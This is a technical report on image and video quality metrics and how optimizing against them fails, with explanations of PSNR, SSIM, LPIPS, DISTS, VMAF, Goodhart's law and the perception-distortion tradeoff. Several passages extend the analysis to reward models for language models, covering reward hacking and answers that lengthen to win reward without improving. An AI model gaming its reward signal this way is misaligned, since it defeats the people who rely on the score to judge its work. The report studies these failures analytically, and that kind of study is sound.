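# Optimizing against image and video quality metrics: what it reveals about the blind spots of learned judges

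## Image and video quality metrics and how they come to be optimized

An image quality metric is a program that gives a picture a score meant to predict how good it will look to people, and a video metric does the same for clips. Engineers rely on these scores because viewing tests are slow and expensive. A streaming company has to choose among many possible encodings of every title, and a researcher training a neural network to sharpen photographs needs scores for millions of intermediate results, far more than any panel could look at. In this report, a judge is an automatic scorer that stands in for human opinion, as these metrics do.

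Developers of video encoders, image generators and super-resolution networks (which enlarge small pictures and fill in detail) tune their systems to raise a quality score. The score usually rises, but people sometimes like the pictures less. The same concern applies to reward models, the learned scorers that AI developers use to train language models. How far a rising score can mislead depends on what the metric or reward model computes, how its makers tested it, and how heavily developers optimize against it.

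### With and without an original

A full-reference metric compares a picture with the undistorted original, while a no-reference metric uses only the picture itself. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also lists reduced-reference metrics, which need only partial information about the original. Full-reference metrics suit compression, where the original is available. A phone snapshot or a generated image has no original, so it can only be evaluated with a no-reference metric.

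A full-reference metric normally gives the original a perfect score, so at least one of the top-scoring pictures is good. A no-reference metric has no original to compare against, so optimizing for its highest score may produce a picture nobody would want. However, most full-reference metrics count every difference from the original as damage, including changes that viewers would welcome.

### PSNR and SSIM

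The oldest measure in common use is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract the two pictures pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts that error on a decibel scale:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here x is the original picture, y is the processed picture, N is the number of pixels, and 255 is the largest value an 8-bit pixel can take. A higher PSNR is better, and halving the mean squared error raises it by about 3 dB.

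Suppose an editor raises every pixel by 10 levels. Each squared difference is 100, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025/100), or 28.1 dB. If the editor instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels, the average squared difference is again 100 and the PSNR is again 28.1 dB. But the first picture is only slightly brighter, which a viewer without the original may never notice, while the second has visible grain over every smooth surface. PSNR is the same for both because it depends on the size of the errors and not on their arrangement. A related weakness is that blurring changes a picture's appearance a lot but its squared error only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

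Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the assumption that human vision is highly adapted for extracting structure from a scene. Their structural similarity index, SSIM, slides a small window over both pictures and compares the statistics inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

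The μ terms are the average brightness in each window, the σ² terms are the variances, and the σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which is large when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants (about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures) keep the fractions stable when the denominators are small. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares both contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

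SSIM does distinguish the two edits above. In a window with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, adding 10 to every pixel leaves the pattern unchanged and gives an SSIM of 0.997. The noise keeps the average the same but adds variance unrelated to the original, which lowers SSIM to about 0.90. The same noise lowers SSIM to 0.52 in a smoother window with a standard deviation of 5, but only to 0.97 in a busier one with a standard deviation of 40. Eyesight works in roughly the same way, since grain is easier to see against a clear sky than in foliage. However, a uniform change in brightness barely lowers SSIM, whether or not viewers mind the change.

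Multi-scale SSIM, or MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on successively smaller versions of the pictures, which allows for a range of viewing distances:

$$\text{MS-SSIM}=l_M^{\,w_M}\prod_{j=1}^{M}(cs_j)^{w_j}$$

Here l is the brightness factor, computed only at the coarsest of the M scales, cs is the contrast-and-pattern factor at scale j, and the exponents w set how much each scale counts. Viewing tests helped set the exponents for MS-SSIM, so even this hand-built formula depends partly on human judgments.

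### Metrics with learned parts

LPIPS, the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares pictures inside a neural network. The network's original job is to recognize objects, and on the way to an answer it computes long lists of numbers, called features, for every region of the picture. LPIPS runs both pictures through the network and measures how far apart their features lie:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat{x}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

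At each position in each layer, the program scales both pictures' feature lists to unit length, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and squares the result. It then averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers' averages. A lower total means the pictures are more similar.

Only the weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgments of 64-by-64-pixel image patches in a dataset called BAPPS. In the main task, people saw an original patch and two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the original, taking around three seconds each time. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, warping and the output of 96 networks that the researchers trained to produce typical neural-network defects. A function fitted directly to the human choices failed to generalize, even with a large dataset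 and many types of distortion, which was a good reason to learn only the weights from them. Features learned for a different task did better. An untrained network did much worse, so the architecture alone does not explain the success.

LPIPS still compares the pictures position by position, and for texture this is a handicap. Two crops from the same lawn look alike to anyone, though no blade of grass in one lines up with a blade in the other. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, give an example in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rate a JPEG-damaged picture of grass above a fresh crop of the same grass, against the human rating. Their own metric, DISTS, accepts the swap. It uses features from a similar network and applies SSIM-like comparisons to each whole feature map, where SSIM itself works in small windows:

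$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}+\beta_{ij}\,\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}\right)$$

The means, variances and covariance here belong to feature map j at stage i of the network. The first fraction compares texture, because a map's average response measures how much of some pattern a picture contains, regardless of where it appears. The second compares structure and depends on position. The researchers set the weights α and β both to match human ratings of 81 photographs under 25 kinds of distortion and to keep the distance small between patches cut from the same texture. They also included the raw pixels as an extra stage so that two different pictures can never have a distance of exactly zero, a guarantee that many other metrics lack.

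VMAF, the metric Netflix developed with several universities, starts with several hand-designed measurements of each frame, such as how much detail it has lost and how much it differs from the next frame. A regression model trained on viewers' ratings turns these measurements into one number, normally between 0 and 100, and the clip's score is the average over its frames. Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix’s VMAF Metric* gives Netflix's rule of thumb that a score near 20 corresponds to a viewer rating of "bad" and 100 to "excellent", which puts 70 between "fair" and "good". MSU's *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, the documentation for a measurement tool from Moscow State University, notes that a score of 100 does not mean that the images match pixel by pixel.

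A fused metric can respond only to what its components measure. *SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment* (2018) criticized the then-current VMAF for making too little use of measurements over time, which matter for defects such as flicker, and proposed two extensions. In June 2026, Netflix announced VMAF v1, a major revision with a partly different set of components, so most published studies of VMAF cover earlier versions.

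These metrics can disagree badly. In *VMAF*, a set of Netflix slides, Li (2019) showed two pictures with nearly the same PSNR, 29.1 and 29.3 dB, but VMAF scores of 20.4 and 69.8, which correspond to "bad" and somewhere above "fair". Another pair had almost equal VMAF scores, 71.1 and 70.2, but PSNRs more than 4 dB apart. At least one of the two metrics must be wrong about some pictures, but finding out which requires human viewers.

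### How researchers validate a metric

The usual measure of image and video quality is the mean opinion score. A panel of viewers rates each picture or clip, often on a five-step scale of bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and the experimenter converts the ratings to numbers and averages them. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, but it also hides disagreement. A picture that everyone rates fair gets the same score as one that half the panel rates excellent and the other half rates bad.

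Researchers then check how well the metric reproduces the panel's order. They rank the test pictures once by mean opinion score and once by the metric, and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a picture's two ranks and n the number of pictures (the formula assumes no ties). A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no relation. If a metric orders five pictures as the viewers did except that it swaps the best two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. That sounds like a good result. For anyone who uses the metric to pick the single best picture, it is a wrong answer.

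Two collections have dominated this kind of testing. LIVE holds about 800 distorted pictures made from 29 originals with 5 kinds of distortion. TID2013 has 3,000, made from 25 originals with 24 kinds of distortion at 5 strengths each. When Ding and colleagues tested DISTS, they ran the common metrics on both collections and on BAPPS. BAPPS needs a different measure because it records people's choices between two patches. If 80% of people chose the first patch, a metric that agrees with them scores 0.8, one that disagrees scores 0.2, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

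| Metric | LIVE, rank correlation | TID2013, rank correlation | BAPPS, agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.873 | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| SSIM | 0.948 | 0.727 | 0.640 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.951 | 0.786 | 0.617 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.670 | 0.692 |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.830 | 0.689 |

The ranking of metrics changes with the test set. LPIPS comes last on TID2013, just behind PSNR, but first on BAPPS. MS-SSIM beats SSIM on both older datasets but falls to the bottom on BAPPS. LPIPS does well on BAPPS partly because its weights were trained on that dataset. But DISTS does almost as well there without having trained on BAPPS or anything like it, so training on BAPPS can't fully explain LPIPS's result.

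People score only 0.739 on BAPPS because they often disagree about which patch is closer. LPIPS closes a bit more than half of the gap between PSNR and people. The part of BAPPS closest to the pictures that optimization produces comes from real image-processing systems (super-resolution, deblurring, colorization and frame interpolation). There, PSNR scores 0.614, LPIPS 0.641 and people 0.695, so LPIPS closes only a third of the gap.

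A high correlation on LIVE or TID2013 is therefore fairly weak evidence of a metric's accuracy on pictures made to score well. Both collections contain distortions that researchers chose in advance, such as noise, blur and JPEG blocks. A network trained to raise SSIM will produce whatever raises it, which may be a strange new pattern that no viewer has ever rated. A larger collection could not cover all the possibilities either. Even a colour patch 64 pixels square has more than 12,000 independent values, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a few thousand rated pictures constrain a function on that space only very loosely.

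Correlation also averages over a wide range of quality. Test collections run from almost intact pictures to badly degraded ones, and most pairs drawn from such a range are easy to order. When developers optimize, they compare candidates near the top of the range that differ only slightly. A metric could be almost useless for these comparisons without losing much of its overall correlation.

The texture experiments of Ding and colleagues show how much worse a validated metric can perform on unfamiliar pictures. They made about 14 variants of each of 10 textures by distortion, by synthesis and by taking new crops from the source, then asked 10 people to rank them. SSIM reached a rank correlation of 0.307, compared with 0.948 on LIVE. LPIPS reached 0.392 and DISTS 0.910. They built the test around the property they had designed into DISTS, so its lead is unsurprising. The low scores of SSIM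 and LPIPS are more informative, because nobody had made these pictures to fool them.

Reusing the same test collections weakens the evidence further. Ding and colleagues warn that metric designers have spent years trying out components on the same few collections and keeping those that raise the correlation with human ratings, so newer metrics may fit the test pictures better than they fit human vision. BAPPS may be developing the same problem. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses it, eight years after its release, to test whether learned representations match human judgments of similarity.

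### How a metric becomes a target

The mildest form of optimization is choosing encoder settings. At a given bitrate (the amount of data per second), an encoder can keep full resolution and accept some blockiness, or drop to a lower resolution and avoid it. Li describes Netflix's Dynamic Optimizer, which searches the possible encodings of a title for the combination with the highest average VMAF at the given bitrate. The search can only pick from what the encoder can produce, which limits how odd the result can look. Developers can also build knowledge of a metric into the encoder. According to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*, the open-source encoder SVT-AV1 has gained a mode that aims for a high VMAF without running VMAF, by applying steps such as sharpening to the picture beforehand.

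A training loss pushes much harder. Here the metric's output is the quantity that a neural network learns to reduce (or to raise, for a metric where higher is better). In the comparison study by Ding and colleagues, for instance, the researchers trained networks to remove noise or blur, enlarge pictures and compress them, each time by minimizing

$$\ell(\phi)=D\big(f_\phi(y),\,x\big)$$

where y is the damaged picture, x the original, f the network with adjustable parameters φ, and D the metric. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would alter D and moves all of them in the helpful direction, thousands of times over. Mean squared error has long been the default choice for D, and MS-SSIM is a common substitute in learned compression. This method needs a metric that is differentiable, meaning that the effect of tiny changes is computable. VMAF is not. Li's slides describe a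 way around this: Li-Heng Chen and others at Netflix and the University of Texas at Austin trained a second network to imitate VMAF and used the imitation as the loss. The compression network then answers to a stand-in for a stand-in for viewers, and an error at either step can mislead it.

With benchmark rankings, people do the optimizing without any such calculation. The Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind the AV1 video format, tests proposed codec changes under common conditions. According to *VMAF*, Netflix's software page for the project, the alliance has made the package its standard tool for computing metrics. The package includes PSNR, SSIM and MS-SSIM as well as VMAF. Engineers have a better case for a change if it raises the scores. Over years and many contributors, this selects for whatever the metrics reward, even if no one sets out to exploit them.

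The last route is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score for it (the reward) and shifts toward outputs that score higher. The judge need not be differentiable, because the training algorithm uses only the score. Nor does it need an original, so the method suits image generators and chatbots, whose requests rarely have one correct answer. The score often comes from a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences whose score then serves to train another model. In the usual recipe, people see two outputs, A and B, and choose one, and the developer fits a scoring function r so that

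$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that about 88% of people will choose A.

A reward model is the same kind of model as LPIPS or VMAF, because its developers fit it to a limited sample of human judgments and then rely on its score for outputs that no person has judged. The raw data can also take the same form, a choice between two options. People pick which of two image patches is closer to a reference for BAPPS, and which of two chatbot answers is better for a reward model.

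## Why a score and the quality it stands for come apart: the theory

A measurement tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several distinct failures that the law covers. Quality metrics fail in three main ways, and each needs a different repair.

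A metric has a blind spot when its score changes little or not at all despite a difference that people care about. For example, a metric may ignore colour, and the fix is to measure it. A property is over-rewarded when adding more of it keeps raising the score past the point where people like it. If pictures keep gaining points for sharpness after they have begun to look harsh, the developers need human ratings of harsh pictures. Averaging failure arises when the processing has to guess at lost detail and the metric penalizes every sharp guess that might be wrong, so a blurred compromise scores best. The usual fix is to add a separate test of whether the output looks real.

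### Different pictures with identical scores

Most metrics convert each picture into a list of measurements and then compare the two lists. If the conversion is many-to-one (not injective), some different pictures produce the same list, and the metric rates them as identical.

Suppose a metric divides a greyscale picture into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and compares only the average brightness of each block. Four pixels of brightness 100 have the same average as two black pixels and two of brightness 200, so a harsh checkerboard can replace a smooth grey wall without changing the score. A picture 64 pixels square has 4,096 pixels but only 1,024 block averages, so there are 3,072 independent ways to change the picture without changing its score.

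Published metrics are less crude than this, but they lose information in similar ways. GMSD (gradient magnitude similarity deviation) compares how steeply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and Ding and colleagues note that this discards the local brightness itself. GMSD loses more information in its last step, when it reduces the similarities computed at every pixel to their standard deviation. Ding and colleagues observe in their comparison study that a picture with severe but perfectly uniform damage therefore gets the best possible score. The neural network inside LPIPS also loses information at each stage, because it sets negative values to zero and shrinks its feature maps.

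A metric can reasonably discard some information, since human vision does too. Ding and colleagues found that they could synthesize convincing new samples of a wide variety of textures from 1,475 numbers, the average responses of their network's feature maps. That is far fewer than the number of pixels in a picture. A metric that compared only these averages would ignore where each detail lies, which is harmless for gravel but a serious failure for a page of print.

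An injective metric can also have blind spots, because injectivity only rules out exact ties. DISTS is injective, but a visible change may still barely affect its score.

Within a family of equally scored pictures, the metric does not determine which one training produces. The outcome depends on other factors, such as the starting point, the design of the network or, in a codec, the number of bits each picture needs. An encoder that maximizes a score at a fixed bitrate will choose the picture in each family that needs the fewest bits and use the bits it saves wherever they raise the score. Several of the metrics that Ding and colleagues compared work only on greyscale pictures, so the researchers had to adapt them to colour. If an encoder were tuned on one of the original versions, bits used for colour would not raise its score, and it would do best by dropping colour altogether.

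### Attributes that compete for a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this situation in general terms. A person values L attributes of the world, but the optimizer's target, the proxy, includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommender system include ad revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. In the model, the person's true utility U and a cost C both strictly increase with every attribute, each attribute has a lower limit, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.

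Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has fallen to its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

A small case shows how utility changes along the way. Let a be the brightness detail in a compressed picture and b the colour detail, and let

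$$U=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b},\qquad a+b\le 1,\qquad a,b\ge 0$$

The square roots give each kind of detail diminishing returns, and the limit of 1 represents the available bits. The proxy depends only on a. Suppose the encoder starts at a = b = 0.2 and keeps colour fixed until it has used all the bits.

| a (counted) | b (omitted) | Budget used | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.894 |
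| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.154 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.342 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.265 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.095 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

While there are unspent bits, raising the proxy also raises U, from 0.894 to 1.342. After that, every extra bit for brightness has to come from colour, and U falls to 1 while the proxy keeps rising. Moving the last hundredth of the budget from colour to brightness does disproportionate harm, because each bit taken from colour lowers U more when little colour is left. An encoder that maximized U would split the bits evenly and reach 1.414.

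The final state in this example is well below the peak but still better than the start. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects to the paper's stronger result, that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually makes utility as low as one likes. That result holds only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and a picture's colour cannot fall below zero. It also requires that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Neth shows that this second condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Picture quality presumably has one, since a picture can hardly get worse once nobody can recognize anything in it.

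Neth proposes a more useful condition. Optimization will leave things worse than they started if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. In the example, no colourless picture can exceed U = 1, so the condition holds when optimization starts at a = b = 0.3, where U is 1.095, but not when it starts at a = b = 0.2. An encoder's developers could check the equivalent condition by asking a viewing panel whether the best colourless picture at their bitrate looks worse than the encoder's current output.

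Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy during optimization, so that it always counts the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of budget. In the example, that would mean counting colour as soon as it became scarce. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute at some point, and a proxy was used because the attributes are hard to measure.

The model doesn't apply where attributes don't compete. A network that enlarges photographs has no bit budget, and rendering colours correctly may not make it worse at edges. Nothing then pushes colour accuracy towards its minimum, although the score doesn't keep colours accurate either. Competition can also be harmless. Neth gives a case where utility is x + 2y, x + y cannot exceed 5, and the proxy counts only y. Since y adds more utility per unit of budget, putting the whole budget into y maximizes both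 the proxy and utility.

The theorems also describe only the end point of optimization, and developers usually stop much earlier. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published a summary of the reviews that lists applicability to real settings as a concern. Codecs are among the settings that fit the theorems better, because they have an explicit budget that every kind of detail shares.

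### Credit beyond the range of the data

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of each attribute is always better. But people like added sharpness and contrast only up to a point, beyond which they like the result less. A metric can measure such a property accurately and still mislead if its makers never collected ratings from beyond that point.

Suppose viewers' liking for a picture sharpened with strength s, relative to the unsharpened one, is 2s − s². Liking peaks at s = 1 and returns to zero at s = 2. The metric's makers collect ratings only for strengths between 0 and 0.5, where more sharpening always helps, and fit a straight line to them. The best line is about 0.04 + 1.5s. Within that range it is never off by more than about 0.04, and it ranks all the rated pictures correctly, so its rank correlation with viewers is 1. But an optimizer that can sharpen up to s = 2 will choose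 s = 2, where the predicted liking is 3.04 and the actual liking is 0.

To fix this, the makers need ratings of pictures with s above 1. A more flexible curve would not reliably solve the problem, because noisy ratings from the lower range contain little information about where liking peaks. An additional measurement would not reliably solve it either, since the metric already measures sharpness. The best-known suspected case in video is the credit VMAF gave for added contrast in the versions before Netflix's recent revision. Reward models may have a similar problem with length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could learn to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Optimization would then produce longer answers that are no better.

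*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls the general problem extremal Goodhart. Optimization moves into a region where the old correlation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The change can be abrupt, so small trials may give no warning, and a high correlation on tested cases offers no protection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. It considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a model's original behaviour. That correlation places no limit on the true reward for actions the original model never takes.

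A bound on the metric's worst error would be much more useful. If a metric's score is within e points of the true quality for every possible picture, then the picture it scores highest is at most 2e points worse than the best one. This is because the metric can overrate the first picture by at most e and underrate the second by at most e. But validation on a test collection estimates only the typical error.

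In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is the error. They model optimization as keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for true quality and strong when it is harmful. Which version applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

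*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising expected quality. For example, if the errors are independent of quality, with variances of 1 for quality and 0.25 for error, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold m grows as about 0.8m. But as m rises, the correlation between score and quality among those candidates shrinks towards zero. A metric can therefore look useless for comparing the top candidates even though selecting by it raised their expected quality.

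In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, selecting for high scores lowers quality, because very large errors are fairly common and fall mostly on the worst candidates. With one choice of parameters, the average quality is 1 among all candidates but only about 0.0025 among those that score above 20. Over-sharpening follows the same pattern, since the pictures that the straight line overrates most are the ones sharpening has damaged most. However, both analyses treat optimization as a filter on a fixed population. That fairly describes choosing among encodings, but training a network can create kinds of pictures that were not in that population.

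### Why a blur can be the best guess

Averaging failure needs neither missing measurements nor unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a thin white wire crosses a dark background, and the damaged photograph doesn't show whether the wire passes through a particular pixel. The original value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If a network outputs the value g, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12 g^2+\tfrac12(1-g)^2$$

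If a pixel in the original is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected squared error of a guess g is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A network trained on squared error will therefore output mid-grey, a value that the original never has. A realistic network would output 0 or 1 at random. It would be right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error would be 0.5, twice as high. Its PSNR would be 3 dB lower, even though only this network produces pixels that could have come from a real photograph. Across a whole picture, the first network's averaging produces blur.

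Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, show the effect with handwritten digits. They added noise to a grid of 100 small images, some of them blank, and computed the restoration with the lowest squared error, which was blurry. They also tried picking the most probable original for each image. This avoided the blur, but as the noise increased, more of the restored squares came out blank. Blank was often the most probable original because the blank images were all identical, while every digit was different. A rule can therefore produce sharp squares but an unrealistic grid.

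Blau and Michaeli separate two quantities that people often run together. Distortion is the average difference between each output and its original, by any full-reference measure, so SSIM (turned upside down) and LPIPS both count. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a whole match the statistics of natural images:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d\big(p_X,p_{\hat X}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\le D$$

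Here X is the original, Y the damaged picture, X̂ the output, Δ the distortion measure and d a distance between distributions. P(D) is the smallest distance from natural statistics that any method can achieve with an average distortion of at most D. If d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, an ideal observer can tell outputs from real pictures with probability ½ + ½d. The observer is always right about the network that always outputs grey (d = 1), but can only guess with the network that outputs 0 or 1 (d = 0).

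They prove that P(D) never rises as D rises, and that the curve is convex for most common choices of d. The proof requires no assumption about the distortion measure. The first result follows almost directly, because allowing more distortion can only widen the choice of methods. Two companion theorems explain why minimizing distortion reduces realism. If only one method minimizes the distortion, its output may happen to match the statistics of real images for one type of picture and damage, but arbitrarily small changes to that setting can break the match. If several methods tie for the minimum, as they can with a many-to-one metric, at least one of them is unrealistic.

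A better full-reference metric therefore cannot remove the tradeoff between distortion and realism in general, though it can reduce it. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution algorithms against six distortion measures, including SSIM and a distance between neural-network features. In every plot, no algorithm achieved both low distortion and high realism, although the tradeoff tended to be weaker for measures that capture the content of the picture. They measured realism with NIQE, a no-reference metric, so the plots depend on how well another automatic metric measures realism.

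The theory applies only when the damage has destroyed information. If the damaged picture determines the original exactly, an algorithm doesn't have to guess, and there is no tradeoff. The theory also defines perceptual quality more narrowly than a viewing panel would, since a panel may prefer a retouched portrait to an authentic photograph. Under the theory's definition, an algorithm could achieve perfect realism by ignoring its input and returning random real photographs. A developer who wants a realistic picture that is also faithful to the original therefore has to control both realism and fidelity.

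### What realism costs

For squared error the price has an exact formula. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the lowest possible error at each level of realism:

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

D* is the lowest error any method can reach, P* is how far the outputs of the method that reaches it lie from natural statistics, and P is the distance from natural statistics that the developer will accept. The formula holds for any type of picture or damage, but only with squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the wire example, D* is 0.25, and P* is 0.5 because every output has to move from 0.5 to either 0 or 1.

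| Output for the uncertain pixel | Departure from real pixels, P | Mean squared error | Loss of PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | none |
| 0.25 or 0.75 at random | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 1.0 dB |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0 | 0.5000 | 3.0 dB |

The middle row averages the outputs of the other two methods. Freirich and colleagues prove that such mixtures are optimal all along the curve, provided that no equally realistic method is more accurate than the realistic one used. The first improvements in realism reduce accuracy less than later ones do. Halving the departure loses only a third as many decibels as eliminating it.

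Requiring perfect realism raises the lowest achievable squared error by at most 3 dB, and often by less. Suppose the original value follows a bell curve with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1. The lowest-error method halves the noisy value, for an error of 0.5, but its outputs vary less than the original values. Multiplying by 0.707 instead restores the natural variance and raises the error only to 0.586, an increase of 0.7 dB. Freirich and colleagues find that the full 3 dB increase occurs when some components can be recovered exactly from the damaged picture and it contains no information about the rest. They consider that unlikely in most practical restoration tasks.

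Compression is different, because the encoder chooses which information to keep. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* that requiring perfect realism at a fixed bitrate exactly doubles the lowest achievable squared error. They assume that successive pieces of the source are independent and follow the same distribution, which isn't true of neighbouring parts of a photograph. They also prove that an encoder designed for the lowest squared error remains optimal when the output has to look real, so only the decoder has to change. In theory, a company could therefore improve the realism of files it has already encoded.

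The encoder and decoder in that proof share no random numbers. Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain that sharing them changes what a codec can achieve, and that some of the theory assumes an unlimited supply, which real systems don't have. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) treats the limited case for bell-curve sources and again finds a threshold. If the realism requirement is loose enough, the lowest-distortion code already meets it. Beyond the threshold, tightening the requirement raises the distortion.

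Newer methods make it easier to choose a point on the curve. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) built a single network with a setting that ranges from the lowest error to the most realistic output. They proved that it follows the optimal curve exactly for a simple bell-curve source and observed similar behaviour on photographs of faces. The tradeoff remains, so someone still has to choose the setting.

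Metrics that tolerate rearranged texture, such as DISTS, reduce averaging failure in a different way, but this tolerance can create a blind spot. Suppose one of two neighbouring pixels is black and the other white, but the order is unknown. Squared error again favours two grey pixels. A metric that compares only the pair's average and variance gives either order a perfect score and penalizes grey, so a network trained on it will produce a sharp pair. Nobody will notice the wrong order in a lawn, but in small print it could turn one letter into another without lowering the score.

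## Searching for pictures that a metric misjudges

The theory predicts that a metric will have blind spots, but not what they look like in a real metric. Researchers can find out by optimizing a single picture directly, without training a network. A program starts with some picture, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the metric's score, changes the pixels accordingly and repeats. People then look at the resulting picture.

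### Holding one metric fixed

Wang and Simoncelli (2008) used this idea to compare two metrics in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*. They searched for a pair of pictures that get the same score from one metric and scores as far apart as possible from the other. If viewers see a clear difference in quality, the first metric is wrong about that pair.

Their introductory example compares two models of the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose a screen can show brightnesses from 10 to 200, and the search starts with a square of 100 on a background of 50, for a difference of 50 and a ratio of 1. With the difference fixed at 50, the ratio can range from 5 (a square of 60 on 10) down to 0.33 (200 on 150). With the ratio fixed at 1, the difference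 can range from 10 (20 on 10) to 100 (200 on 100). Viewers only need to compare the two images in each of these pairs. If 60 on 10 has visibly stronger contrast than 200 on 150, the difference model is wrong.

Photographs have too many pixels for such a direct solution, so Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared error with SSIM step by step:

1. Add random noise to an original photograph to make the starting picture.
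2. Compute the gradient of each metric, which is the direction in which small pixel changes raise its value fastest.
3. Remove from the SSIM gradient the part that lies along the MSE gradient, and take a small step in the direction that remains.
4. Adjust the picture slightly so that its MSE returns exactly to the starting value.
5. Repeat until SSIM stops rising. Then search for the lowest SSIM in the same way, and finally swap the two metrics.

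Step 3 uses the formula

$$g=g_{\mathrm{SSIM}}-\frac{g_{\mathrm{SSIM}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{MSE}}}{g_{\mathrm{MSE}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{MSE}}}\;g_{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Each starting picture yields two pairs, one with equal MSE and one with equal SSIM. In one example, the starting picture had an MSE of 1,024, or a PSNR of about 18 dB. Of the two pictures with that MSE, one had very high quality and the other had lost many of the original's important structures. The two pictures with equal SSIM both had obvious artifacts, but the one with damage concentrated in a few places looked worse overall. This can happen because SSIM averages over windows, so severe damage to a few windows can lower the score no more than slight damage to many.

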